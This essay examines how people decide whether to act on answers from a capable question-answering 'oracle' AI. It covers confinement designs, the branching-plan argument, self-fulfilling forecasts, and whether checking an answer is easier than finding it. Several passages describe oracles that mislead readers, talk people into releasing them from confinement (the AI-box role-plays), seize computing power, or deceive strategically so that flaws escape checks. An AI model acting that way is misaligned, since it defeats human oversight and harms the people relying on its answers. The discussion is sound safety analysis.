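# How people decide which answers of a capable question-answering system to act on

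## What is left for people to decide when an AI system only answers questions?

A question-answering system is an AI system that gives answers and leaves every action to people. A pocket calculator is a narrow example. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, usually call a highly capable, general question-answering system an oracle. The user is the person who receives an answer and decides whether to act on it. Nearly all the good or harm that such a system does depends on that decision.

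The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to LessWrong's reference entry *Oracle AI*. His book *Superintelligence* compares oracles with two kinds of system that act. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014) summarises the distinction: a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, while a sovereign acts on its own to pursue aims that may be long-range. If a school wanted to spend less on heating, an oracle would describe which changes to make, a genie would reprogram the boilers and stop, and a sovereign would go on running the heating for years. The line between an oracle and a genie is not sharp. A genie that describes its plan and waits for consent is an oracle until someone agrees, and if people build whatever an oracle describes, the result is much like using a genie.

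Current language models fit the definition when someone asks for guidance and then decides alone what to do. This use is common. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that practical guidance was the largest category of consumer requests to ChatGPT in September 2026, at 28.1%. Models go beyond the definition when they run as agents. For example, the "always-on" assistants in OpenAI's *Introducing dots* have worked through projects on their own since September 2026, though people can review and approve their actions.

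### The dispute over oracles and tools

People have often proposed the oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, as a way to avoid the difficulty of giving AI the right goals. They reason that such a system needs no goals at all. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this early on, in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). He argues that almost all possible responses to a hard question are wrong or useless, so a machine that regularly produces a right one has to select which information to gather and which methods of solution to try. Each of those selections is already a search directed at an end. Telling a stranger the time seems to involve no goal only because we overlook the watch, the trained eye and the wish to be helpful. A search powerful enough to answer hard questions may also find means that nobody had in mind. The LessWrong entry gives the stock example of a system that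 seizes computing power to improve its answers.

Yudkowsky's essay also argues that an AI system that acted in the world with a full grasp of human values would itself foresee the consequences of its actions and avoid the ones people would reject. With an oracle, whoever reads the answer may have to do that work, possibly for a design that no human was able to invent. Yudkowsky thought an oracle would be about as hard to build safely as a system that acts, though he did not call it impossible.

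Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) were more favourable, though cautious, concluding in *Thinking inside the box* that oracles are probably safer than AI systems left free to act. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, offers a reason. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an acting system to carry their own values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays confined and answers accurately. Since the specification can leave out everything the groups disagree about, it is far shorter and presumably easier to meet. This argument has some force for building the system, but less for using it, because each group still applies its own values when it chooses questions and acts on the answers. An oracle could meet the specification by accurately answering a question from someone planning a murder.

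Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wanted to do without the goal-driven oracle altogether. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked, took Google Maps as the model. The program scores possible routes by such things as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and the driver can follow it, change the settings or throw it away. Karnofsky described this as a program in two steps:

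1. Calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D.
2. Report A to the user, with its likely effects and the other actions that scored well.

An agent has the same first step as a tool, but its second step is to execute A. The tool has no instruction to bring about a high value of P in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone, though it might misread a question and rank the wrong option first.

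Yudkowsky replied later that year, criticizing the reporting step. A chess computer's full reason for recommending a pawn move is a search tree with billions of positions. If a program explains why a certain DNA sequence will yield a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to confirm even that the protein folds as predicted. A program required to give only reports that people understand would need some measure of the user's understanding, and it would select among possible explanations by their predicted effect on the user's beliefs, which is uncomfortably close to steering the user. Yudkowsky also noted that no program can score every possible action, so the top-ranked one is just a good one that its search method happened to find.

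Karnofsky's distinction is a real one, and plenty of software still works the way he described. But the trouble with reporting does not depend on whether the system has goals. A tool with no aims of any kind can still hand over a recommendation whose reasons are too long for anyone to read, and the user has to do something with it. (How often checking an answer is easier than finding it is a dispute of its own.)

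### What the user can do, and the two errors

When an AI system takes actions, people have to make it safe before they switch it on, or watch it closely enough to stop it in time. A bad answer from a question-answering system does nothing until someone acts on it. Much of the burden of safety therefore falls on deciding whether to act on each new answer. Confining the system more securely does not remove that burden. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly confined oracle still affects the world through its answers, because they are meant to influence what people do.

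The protection a human decision gives depends on what the user can see. Grace raises this problem for a genie that previews its plans, but it applies to any system that recommends large plans. A large plan has too many consequences to cover in a short conversation, so the system must summarise them. The user will notice a subtle flaw only if the summary draws attention to it. If the system is wrong about what the user values and does not detect the mistake, its summary will probably leave out the detail that mattered. Users are also under pressure to decide quickly because, as Grace also notes, having a person understand every decision in full would slow everything down, perhaps so much that closely supervised systems could not compete with unsupervised ones.

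Suppose a family finds a damp patch on a bedroom wall, and a contractor offers to inject the wall with a damp-proofing chemical for a good deal of money. The family describes the patch to a question-answering system, which answers that the damp is condensation and that they should ventilate the room and skip the treatment. The family can now do any of five things.

- They can act on the answer: open the vents and turn the contractor down.
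- They can refuse it and book the treatment.
- They can check further, for instance by taping a square of foil over the patch for a day or two. Moisture on the side facing the room suggests condensation, and moisture behind the foil suggests water coming through the wall.
- They can ask again, adding that the gutter above that wall overflows when it rains.
- They can try a small step, such as ventilating for two weeks while the contractor's quote stays open.

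Asking again takes little effort, but the second answer comes from the same source as the first, so repetition adds little support. It is more useful for exposing a misunderstanding, as the detail about the gutter might. Taking a small step first tests the answer, but only when the action can be done in parts and the result shows soon enough. A surgical operation, for example, can't be tried in part. Refusing is often less safe than it looks, because it commits the family to whatever they would have done without the system, here an expensive injection. Delaying has the same effect as refusing for as long as the delay lasts.

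People can make two errors when deciding whether to act on an answer. A false acceptance is acting on an answer that is wrong or harmful, which includes an accurate answer that does damage when someone follows it. If the family ventilates through the winter to treat condensation but the gutter was the cause, the wall keeps soaking and the timber behind it rots. A false refusal is declining to act on an answer that is right and useful. If the cause was condensation and the family rejects that answer, they pay to treat the wall when opening a window would have been enough.

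A user can avoid all false acceptances by never acting on an answer, but then the system is of no use. Acting on every answer avoids all false refusals but means accepting every wrong answer. How many false refusals a user should tolerate to prevent one false acceptance depends on how much harm each would do, which changes from question to question. The errors also differ in how easily people discover them. A family that fails to treat a damp wall that needs it will find the rotten timber sooner or later, but after a needless injection the damp patch may well fade in spring anyway, and the family will credit the treatment.

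### Three ways an answer can be bad

If the same answer, "it is condensation", is a bad one, the family can't tell why from what they see on the screen. The system may have weighed the evidence poorly and been mistaken. It may have answered a different question, correctly reporting the most common cause of damp patches in bedrooms when the family meant to ask about this wall. Or the company that runs the system may sell dehumidifiers and have tuned it to find condensation wherever it can, in which case the answer is meant to mislead.

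Mistakes, answers to the wrong question, and misleading answers need different remedies. A mistake is unrelated to what the user can check, so a test like the foil, or a source that does not share the system's weaknesses, has a fair chance of catching it. An answer to the wrong question can survive any amount of fact-checking, since every statement in it may be correct. It helps to restate the purpose behind the question and see whether the answer serves it. Misleading answers are harder to deal with. If an answer was chosen for its effect on the reader, its faults will tend to lie where the reader cannot look, so passing the checks the reader is known to use is weaker evidence that the answer is sound.

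Karnofsky expected that a tool might misread a question but saw no reason to expect it to trick people. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately make the opposite, pessimistic assumption. In their model, the oracle picks one output from a list, at least one output on the list would lead people to release the oracle from confinement, and release brings the highest possible reward. A system that maximises reward then picks that output, whatever the question was. It is uncertain whether any text could persuade a reader to do this. The main evidence in this literature is a set of five role-plays that *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recounts. Yudkowsky played a confined AI, and the other player stood to gain ten dollars for keeping it in. Yudkowsky talked the other player into letting it out in three of the five games. Five informal games between humans are not enough to estimate how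 often this would happen, but they show that a person who has been warned, and has a small incentive to hold firm, can still be persuaded by conversation alone.

The counterfactual oracle, one of two designs that Armstrong and O'Rourke propose, is meant to remove the incentive to mislead. It makes a forecast o of some measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit. On rare, randomly selected occasions, the system hides the forecast from everyone, waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle according to a score such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F. On all other occasions, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads its output. Its reward is therefore I × S(F, o), where S is the score and I is 1 if the forecast stayed hidden and 0 if it did not. Influencing a reader can never raise that reward, because people read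 the forecast only when the reward is zero. The oracle does best by stating the expected value of F *given that nobody sees the forecast*.

That last condition can make the answers people read inaccurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, in a simulated market where published forecasts influence investors and customers. If people see the forecast, a company's profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have earned 6 with no forecast, the network predicts 6, people read the prediction, and the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. The design was meant to rule out misleading answers, but it produced forecasts of what a company would earn if nobody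 read them, while an investor reading a forecast wants to know what the company will actually earn.

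## Why can the advice not be written out in full beforehand?

A profit forecast answers a single question, but many of the jobs people would most like help with, such as developing a drug or steering a company through a recession, take months. The right step in March depends on what happened in February. If a question-answering system could write out all its advice for such a job at the start, people could study all of it without hurry, show it to experts and argue about it before acting on any part.

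Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), has argued that advice for hard tasks usually cannot be written out in full beforehand. He made the argument in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), a LessWrong post by Raemon that reconstructs a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. The post claims that asking an oracle for a plan does not avoid the danger of powerful AI, because most plans that would achieve something very hard involve gaining resources in ways people would object to, and someone still has to find the rare good one. Soares adds that there may be no complete plan to inspect.

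### The branching argument

A contingent plan is a plan that sets out what to do for each thing that people might observe along the way. Soares's argument against writing one in full has three premises:

1. Success at a hard task in the real world depends on observations that nobody has made yet.
2. A plan written in advance therefore needs instructions for every possible series of observations, and the number of series multiplies with each step.
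3. Some observations are so surprising that the right response is to rethink the subject. Whoever writes the plan has to do that rethinking in advance for every surprise that might occur, including all the ones that never will.

Suppose the family with the damp wall takes a reading once a week for 20 weeks, and each time the wall is drier, wetter or unchanged. There are nine possible histories after two weeks and 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, after 20. Reading a plan that covered all of them would take about 110 years at one history per second. If the family instead consults the system after each reading, the system only has to answer 20 times.

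But that figure is a maximum. If the right response depends only on the latest reading and the week, the plan needs 60 instructions, and if the week makes no difference, it needs three. A thermostat can run for decades on two instructions, and robot designers have long used rules that link each sensor reading to a response, because robots have no time to work out a new plan whenever something changes. So the second premise holds only when the right response depends on the history in ways that no short rule captures. For example, a wall that dries for a month and turns wet after a storm suggests a different cause from one that has grown steadily wetter since autumn. In medicine or scientific research, the patterns that matter are far more varied.

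The third premise does not depend on the number of branches. In 1975 most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. A treatment plan from that year could have had a branch for every possible acid measurement but none for antibiotics, because Robin Warren and Barry Marshall did not find the bacterium that causes many ulcers until the early 1980s. A very capable system might have listed a bacterium among the possible causes, but it would then have had to work out the medicine that followed from each possibility, and nearly all of them were false. Soares goes further, saying that in some branches the experiments would point to a different physics, which the planner would also have to work out.

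Soares's alternative is a plan that contains a reasoner, something that can think about results as they arrive. Such a plan can be as short as "do some experiments and make sense of the results." The reasoner can handle a huge range of observations, but it only has to handle the ones that happen. Another commenter compares this to the difference between a function and a lookup table that lists every input beside its output.

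The same commenter points out that people's aims change too. Someone looking for a new job may want a different sort of job by the time an offer arrives, though someone who spends five minutes cleaning the kitchen will still want it cleaner at the end. A complete plan would need branches for such changes of mind, so even a perfect forecast of everything outside the user's head would not be enough to write one.

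### What an oracle can return instead

If a full plan is out of reach, Soares thinks an oracle can respond to a request for one in only four ways:

- It reports that it found no plan.
- It reports that it ran out of memory or time.
- It gives a plan that involves running a reasoner as events unfold.
- It asks for observations as they come in and names one next action each time, usually for reasons that people cannot follow.

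The two reports of failure don't help anyone. The other two outputs may be useful, but both leave people with decisions to make during the work.

When the plan is to run a reasoner, people must decide whether to switch it on. Studying the plan beforehand does not help much, because it does not specify what the reasoner will do. Soares also doubts that the oracle would propose a clean design with clearly stated aims, since a transparent mind is probably harder to design than a messy one that works. Switching on a reasoner that acts by itself may be the last decision people get to make, whereas they would have to judge each answer from one that only gives advice.

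When the oracle names one action at a time, people decide at every step whether to act, and a single step may reveal little about its purpose. In a commenter's example, a chess player asks an oracle for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. The oracle tells the player to ask how the grandmaster's trip to Madrid went, then come back for further instructions. The player takes this for small talk. The grandmaster, who had an affair in Madrid, takes the question as a threat and loses on purpose, and the player never learns why the advice worked.

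Soares seems right that calling a system an oracle does not remove the need to align something, whether that is the reasoner in the plan or the oracle itself. But advice given one step at a time is better than it sounds in the list. People who get 20 separate answers have 20 chances to stop or ask for reasons. Developers could also train such a system on people's ratings of each hour's advice, without rewarding it for how a project stood after six months. It would then have less incentive to pursue a distant result by hidden means. It might also be worse at long projects, though nobody has established by how much.

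### Could a perfect chess book replace live advice?

Soares illustrates the argument with chess. An oracle cannot tell a player at the start of a game which moves to make, because the right moves depend on the opponent's replies and there are too many possible sequences of replies to write down. Chess should be an easy case for anyone who disagrees, because the rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and no experiment will reveal a new kind of piece. The commenters therefore asked whether a superhuman author could write a book of ordinary length that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion.

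One proposal was to fill the book with general principles. Human players already have some, such as capturing towards the centre, leaving the pawns around the king where they are, and moving knights and bishops early to squares from which they have many moves. Each principle covers an enormous number of positions, so the proposal challenges the premise that a plan needs separate instructions for every series of observations. The challenge partly succeeds, and Soares conceded that chess plans can probably be compressed a good deal without including a full reasoner. But principles often conflict, and the beginner has to decide which to follow in a given position. A beginner may not even notice that a capture is available. The commenter who listed the principles doubted that a beginner with a day's worth of them could beat even a modest club player in a half-hour game.

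Others suggested forcing lines, which are sequences of moves that leave the opponent only one sensible reply each time. The plan would still need an instruction for each reply, but the number of possible replies would not multiply. If a line lasts 40 moves and the opponent makes the expected reply 98% of the time, the whole line holds with probability 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. Real openings are much less forcing. A commenter looked up how often strong players, including Carlsen, had chosen the expected replies in one well-known opening, and found frequencies of 73%, 72%, 83%, 100%, 55% and 85%. At those rates, the chance that the game still follows the plan after six moves is 20%, and a typical game needs about 30. An opponent who suspects that the beginner is following a script can also escape it by playing an unusual move. The person who had proposed forcing lines eventually agreed that they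 would not work.

If the author could predict Carlsen perfectly, the book would need only a single half-page list of winning moves. The first premise would then no longer hold, because the author would already know every observation. But Carlsen's choices depend on things like his mood and the games played in the meantime, which the author would also have to predict. Still, the example shows that a task can be long without being uncertain. A recipe can have 50 steps and no branches if the cook knows how the ingredients will behave.

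The most interesting reply was that a perfect book might teach new concepts. Chess players think with concepts such as pressure and development, and someone who lacks them cannot see trouble coming. The book might introduce a hundred more, explained so well that a beginner could spot mistakes in a strong player's moves. This challenges the third premise, because the author would have done the rethinking beforehand. A sceptic answered that the reader limits learning speed more than the book does, but partly conceded after hearing about research on machine teaching, which looks for the smallest set of examples that will teach a given learner. Suppose a learner has to find the point on a line where "no" changes to "yes". Random examples narrow it down slowly, but a teacher who knows the answer can show just two examples, one close to the point on each side. A much better book therefore seems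 possible, though even its defenders did not think it would be enough to beat Carlsen. It would work by making the reader a better reasoner, and the reader would still have to choose each move during the game, as did the players in later experiments with chess advisers.

The strongest reply restricts the first premise to certain tasks. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, objected that the post's argument would have the same structure if the task were winning at chess, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company or taking over the galaxy, so it needs a further reason to apply to curing cancer. One suggestion in the discussion that followed was that tasks isolated from the real world are safer. Isolation also reduces how much a plan has to branch. A proof doesn't depend on future observations, so a system can write it out in full, however hard it was to find. A plan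 for founding a company has to branch because customers and competitors keep reacting. Soares allowed that curing cancer might be closer to the narrow end of this range of tasks, if a huge amount of fast trial and error would be enough.

The branching argument therefore holds for fewer tasks than it first appears to. It applies when people cannot foresee what they will observe, the right response depends on the whole history, and no short rule describes that dependence. Much of medicine, business and research meets these conditions.

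### Predicting a better reasoner

Branching limits what a system can write down, but a different limit applies to the system's users. If Anna, an amateur chess player, could write down the move that a strong chess program would recommend in every position, she could follow the list and play as well as the program. She plays worse than the program, so she cannot write such a list. Yudkowsky named this Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge, who had remarked on how hard it is to write characters cleverer than oneself. The engineers who built IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could not have foreseen all its moves against Garry Kasparov in 1997, or they could have beaten him themselves, but they could still reasonably expect it to play well. People can often be confident about the result that a better reasoner will achieve without knowing how it will get there.

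People cannot write down all the right answers beforehand, because anyone able to do that would not need the system, but they can write down which answers it is permitted to give. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose this in their second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which may choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe to read. In the simplest version, the list contains "yes" and "no". People know every answer the oracle could give before they switch it on, but they still have to ask because they do not know which answer is correct.

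Checking a list of possible answers beforehand works less well when people consult the system repeatedly. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who trust no message longer than five bits, which allows 32 messages. Two messages in a row have 1,024 combinations, and four have over a million. Messages that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. This is a modest worry if the system simply makes mistakes, but a system that gains from misleading people could spread a harmful message over several answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want the reward for each answer settled before anyone asks the next question, so that the system never gains from the combined effect of several answers.

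Vingean uncertainty still allows some rules for sorting answers. Anna may be unable to find a checkmate in five moves but can recognise one on the board, so a rule can accept answers that have a property she can test. A rule of refusing every answer that seems strange fails, however. A user who follows it will avoid accepting some wrong answers but will also reject many of the answers that made the system worth consulting. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that professional commentators first took for a mistake but that turned out to be among the strongest of the match.

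### Answers that change what they describe

Some advice cannot be settled beforehand because giving it changes the facts. If a respected system predicts that a share will rise, investors buy it, which pushes the price up.

The counterfactual oracle deals with this by forecasting what would happen if nobody read the forecast. A low-bandwidth oracle cannot do so, because people always read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking it only about things that the answer will not affect, or else asking questions that are "top answer preserving". Let L be the list of permitted answers, including a blank answer ∅ that means the oracle stays silent, and let R(o′) be the reward for answer o′. A question is top answer preserving if

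argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)),

where "argmax" picks out the answer in L with the highest expected reward. On the left the oracle has said nothing, and on the right it has given its answer. In words, the answer that would have been best if the oracle had kept quiet is still the best one when it speaks.

In one example, an oracle is given a list of companies and asked which one's shares will do best over the next week. It earns (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of companies and r is the rank of the one it named, so naming the winner earns 1 and naming the worst performer earns 0. Suppose there are three companies whose shares would rise by 5%, 4% and 1% if the oracle stayed silent. If naming a company adds half a percentage point to its rise, only the first can win, and the question is top answer preserving. If naming a company adds two points, the second would rise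 by 6% when named and overtake the first. The oracle would then earn 1 for naming either of the first two, and its choice would decide which one won. An investor who reviewed a year of such answers would find a perfect record but learn very little about whether the oracle could forecast.

Forecasts of quantities have the same problem. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulated market, the company whose profit rose from 6 to 7.8 once people read the forecast earns 4.2 plus 0.6 times whatever figure they read. Publishing 7.8 the next time makes the profit 8.88, and publishing 8.88 makes it about 9.5. Each correction closes 40% of the remaining gap to 10.5, the only forecast that comes true when people read it. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that repeatedly retraining a model on outcomes its own predictions have influenced leads to a stable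 model, provided that outcomes respond weakly enough to the predictions and the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved. If each extra unit of forecast profit in the simulated market raised actual profit by more than one unit, the corrections would grow every time and the forecasts would never settle.

So the company has two correct forecasts, 6 if the forecast is sealed in an envelope and 10.5 if it is printed in a newspaper. Choosing between them requires knowing who will read the forecast and what they will do. A forecast can also remain correct after people act on it and still be undesirable. If depositors believe whatever a system predicts about their bank, either "it will fail" or "it will survive" may come true once the system predicts it. If the system chose to predict failure, checking the prediction against the outcome would not show that it had done anything wrong.

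### What people can settle in advance

People cannot write down the answers beforehand, but they can prepare much else, starting with the question. Someone has to decide what would count as a good outcome and how to tell whether it happened. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a counterfactual oracle can usefully answer whether a medical treatment will work only if, when its answer stays hidden, someone still tries the treatment and records the result. For a question such as which research project to fund, they suggest funding both the project the oracle names and one picked at random from the same list, then rewarding the oracle for the difference between their results. Without the second project, a success would show little about the oracle's choice, because the other projects might have succeeded too.

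People can choose their checks beforehand too. The family can agree to tape foil over the damp patch whatever the system answers, and decide how they will read the result. This helps keep them from skipping the test because the answer was persuasive. They can also decide how sure they need to be before turning the contractor down, which depends mainly on how bad each possible mistake would be. And they can choose a default in case they have not decided by a certain date. If the contractor's quote expires on Friday, they might agree to let it lapse and keep ventilating, because they can ask for another quote later.

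These arrangements work like the thermostat's two rules and fail when something happens that nobody planned for. Suppose in the ninth week the system suggests a slow leak from a heating pipe inside the wall. The foil test cannot distinguish that from rain coming through, because both leave moisture behind the foil. Someone in the family has to notice this and think of another test, such as checking whether the boiler pressure drops overnight.

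## When is checking an answer easier than finding it?

The family might never have thought of a leaking heating pipe, but once the system suggests one, they can test the idea with the boiler's pressure gauge. Alignment researchers often say that "verification is easier than generation", meaning that people can confirm answers they could not have found. If this holds for most advice, people can make good use of systems that know far more than they do. When they can't check an answer, they have to trust the system or do without its help.

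### Problems with a quick check

The idea that checking an answer can be easier than finding it comes partly from computer science. To find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, a person could divide it by 2, 3, 5 and each later prime until one divides it exactly, which happens on the 23rd attempt. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. With numbers hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply almost instantly, but this kind of search becomes hopeless.

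P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most experts believe P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they differ, some answers can be checked quickly but not found quickly.

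Wentworth objects that this tells us little about problems in general, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the problem of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes. This is trivial, since one line that prints "hello" is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. Even a single short program can be very hard to check. For example, a program of a few lines can search for positive whole numbers that satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n greater than 2, and stop if it finds any. It never halts, because no such numbers exist, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove that.

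The usual reply is that a user has to check only one answer, so they don't need a method that works on all of them. If someone asks for a program that halts and can't tell whether the one they receive does, they can ask for one that obviously halts. A defender of this view compared it to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is 6.0000001 inches tall, the customer can ask for a taller one instead of finding a better ruler.

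I think the reply succeeds against the halting example, but it assumes that some version of the answer is both good and easy to check. Often there isn't one, and then sending answers back produces false refusals.

A user can also check an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing the results. Checking therefore never has to take much more work than finding the answer, but this method does not help with problems the user cannot solve.

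Wentworth replied that checking becomes hard when somebody is trying to get a bad answer past the check, because the checker has to rule out every flaw and the adversary needs only one. This makes it easier to write secure software than to confirm that a stranger's software is secure. The defender accepted this but said that a flaw is usually easy to recognise once someone points it out. In one contest, programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly does something malicious, and the defender found that laypeople could quickly follow the winning tricks after an explanation. Wentworth answered that nobody would have noticed the most effective tricks, and that juries decide unreliably even though each side's lawyer points out the flaws in the other's case. In software, at least, people can settle such arguments by attacking the program and seeing whether it breaks.

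### The dispute over consequential advice

Most advice is good or bad because of what happens after people follow it. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky argues that people cannot tell, by inspecting the output of a much more capable system, whether its consequences will be good. The output takes effect in a world that nobody fully understands. A plan that does what people could not do themselves also has to draw on facts they lack, and without those facts they cannot trace its effects. He gives the example of showing an air conditioner's design to people in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not see why cold air would come out, because they would not know the physics.

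However, they could build the machine and feel whether it cools a room. This test wouldn't show whether the fluid inside it is poisonous.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He called the claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because in almost every field of research and development people find it much easier to check work than to produce it. He offered this as practical experience and did not argue for it at length. He also conceded that powerful AI systems may well disempower humanity deliberately, and that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failures will not force them to solve it in time.

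*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) traces most of Wentworth's differences with Christiano to this point. He claims that if he thoroughly researched almost any object in his house, he would find faults that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers do not know to look for these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. For example, he had often sat at desks where the screen's position bent his neck at a bad angle, and he noticed only when his neck hurt. Even then, finding the cause took some work. Wentworth expects people who delegate research to AI to receive work with the same kind of faults.

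Several commenters replied that he was attacking a different claim, since checking can be hard and still be easier than making. A buyer who doesn't know how to make a pepper grinder can see that one grinds pepper, and would do far worse building one from scratch. One commenter added that an investigation with a large enough budget could improve almost any product, but a shopper with a small budget only needs to end up better off. Another disputed the whole account of Christiano's view, saying that Christiano does not think checking is generally easy and regards judging job candidates as a hard problem. Christiano did not join the discussion.

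Wentworth answered that a system is dangerous if people's survival depends on even one property that is hard to check. His main candidate is whether the system is strategically deceiving people. If they cannot check that, being able to check everything else will not save them. A commenter thought this too pessimistic, because developers who catch simple kinds of deception learn something about how often their training produces deception, and can stop and change the training.

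A related argument is that sound answers may be a tiny fraction of convincing ones. If 2²⁰⁰ research proposals would convince a reviewer and only 2¹⁰⁰ of those are sound, a system that picks at random among the convincing ones will almost never pick a sound one. Christiano's side objected that, by the same reasoning, human researchers would almost never produce sound proposals either, since they also want to convince reviewers. Researchers mostly avoid the problem because they reach their proposals by trying to find out what is true. So the danger depends on how a system arrives at its answers, and a reviewer who sees only the finished proposal may be unable to tell how the system arrived at it.

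Yudkowsky is right about a particular piece of advice only if people have little to go on except the advice itself. They must be unable to try it on a small scale, get trustworthy help finding flaws, ask for a version they understand, or undo the damage if they are wrong. Christiano has to assume that people can do enough of these things, and that a fair chance of catching each flaw is sufficient because they can repair the ones they miss. Wentworth has to assume that users often don't know which properties matter and, with dangerous AI, that missing one could be fatal. Christiano's assumptions fit most everyday advice, including what to do about a damp wall, but they are much less secure for a large plan that people can carry out only once.

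### Proofs that a machine can check

People can check an answer by having a machine check a proof, running a test, inspecting the parts, waiting for results or judging whether they value the outcome. Many answers need more than one of these checks, and each leaves something unchecked.

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The check is mechanical, so it works even on proofs far too long for anyone to read. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, September 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into the language of the proof assistant Lean in 11 days. A person reading one line per second, day and night, would need five months to read the 13 million lines.

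Lean also certified a proof of a conjecture by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis that autumn. They had conjectured that every polynomial of a certain kind has at least one input bit that substantially influences its value. This would imply that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run. After Lean accepted the proof, four researchers who had proved a special case in August studied it and wrote an exposition for other experts.

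In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) admitted he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone over it and understood it. An earlier attempted proof that Aaronson wrote about in 2019 turned out to be wrong.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, so people still have to confirm that this statement is the one they care about. The influence of a bit, for instance, is the change in the polynomial's value when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI gives the example

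f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃,

where each x is 0 or 1. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only on the half of inputs where x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. If the file defined influence incorrectly, Lean could certify a flawless proof of a different theorem.

People also have to work out what a theorem implies. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy, meaning quantum computers outperforming ordinary ones, was dead. Aaronson answered that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist. The theorem doesn't affect the best-known quantum algorithm, Peter Shor's method for factoring large numbers. An investor who sold shares in a quantum computing company because of Domingos's post would have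 been misled about what the theorem implies, even though its proof was correct.

Proofs about software have similar limits. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs many generated inputs to see whether they crash. The proofs cover every input up to a set size, including those that such tests never try.

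EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that the programs exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed data into the libraries, and to inputs under 64 megabytes. They assume a particular model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs, so testing could not have covered them all.

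But the proofs do not establish that any library's output is correct. A calendar library could give the wrong weekday for every date and never crash. The proofs also do not cover other entry points, larger inputs or differences between a real computer and the model.

Better methods can reduce how much users have to take on trust. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presented a machine-checked proof about a complete program running on x86, a much more widely used type of processor. The proof is about the machine code itself, so users don't have to trust the compiler that produced it from source code. Someone still has to state what the program should do. Wentworth expects this to take at least as much work as writing the program, if the person knows what they want precisely enough to state it at all. "It never crashes" is unusually easy to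 specify because it makes sense as a requirement for nearly every program.

### Tests, parts, results and values

When nobody can supply a proof, the quickest check is often to try the answer. A shopkeeper who asks for a program to calculate sales tax can run it on last month's receipts. This test covers only those receipts, and a program designed to mislead could give correct totals for every past date and start overcharging next month.

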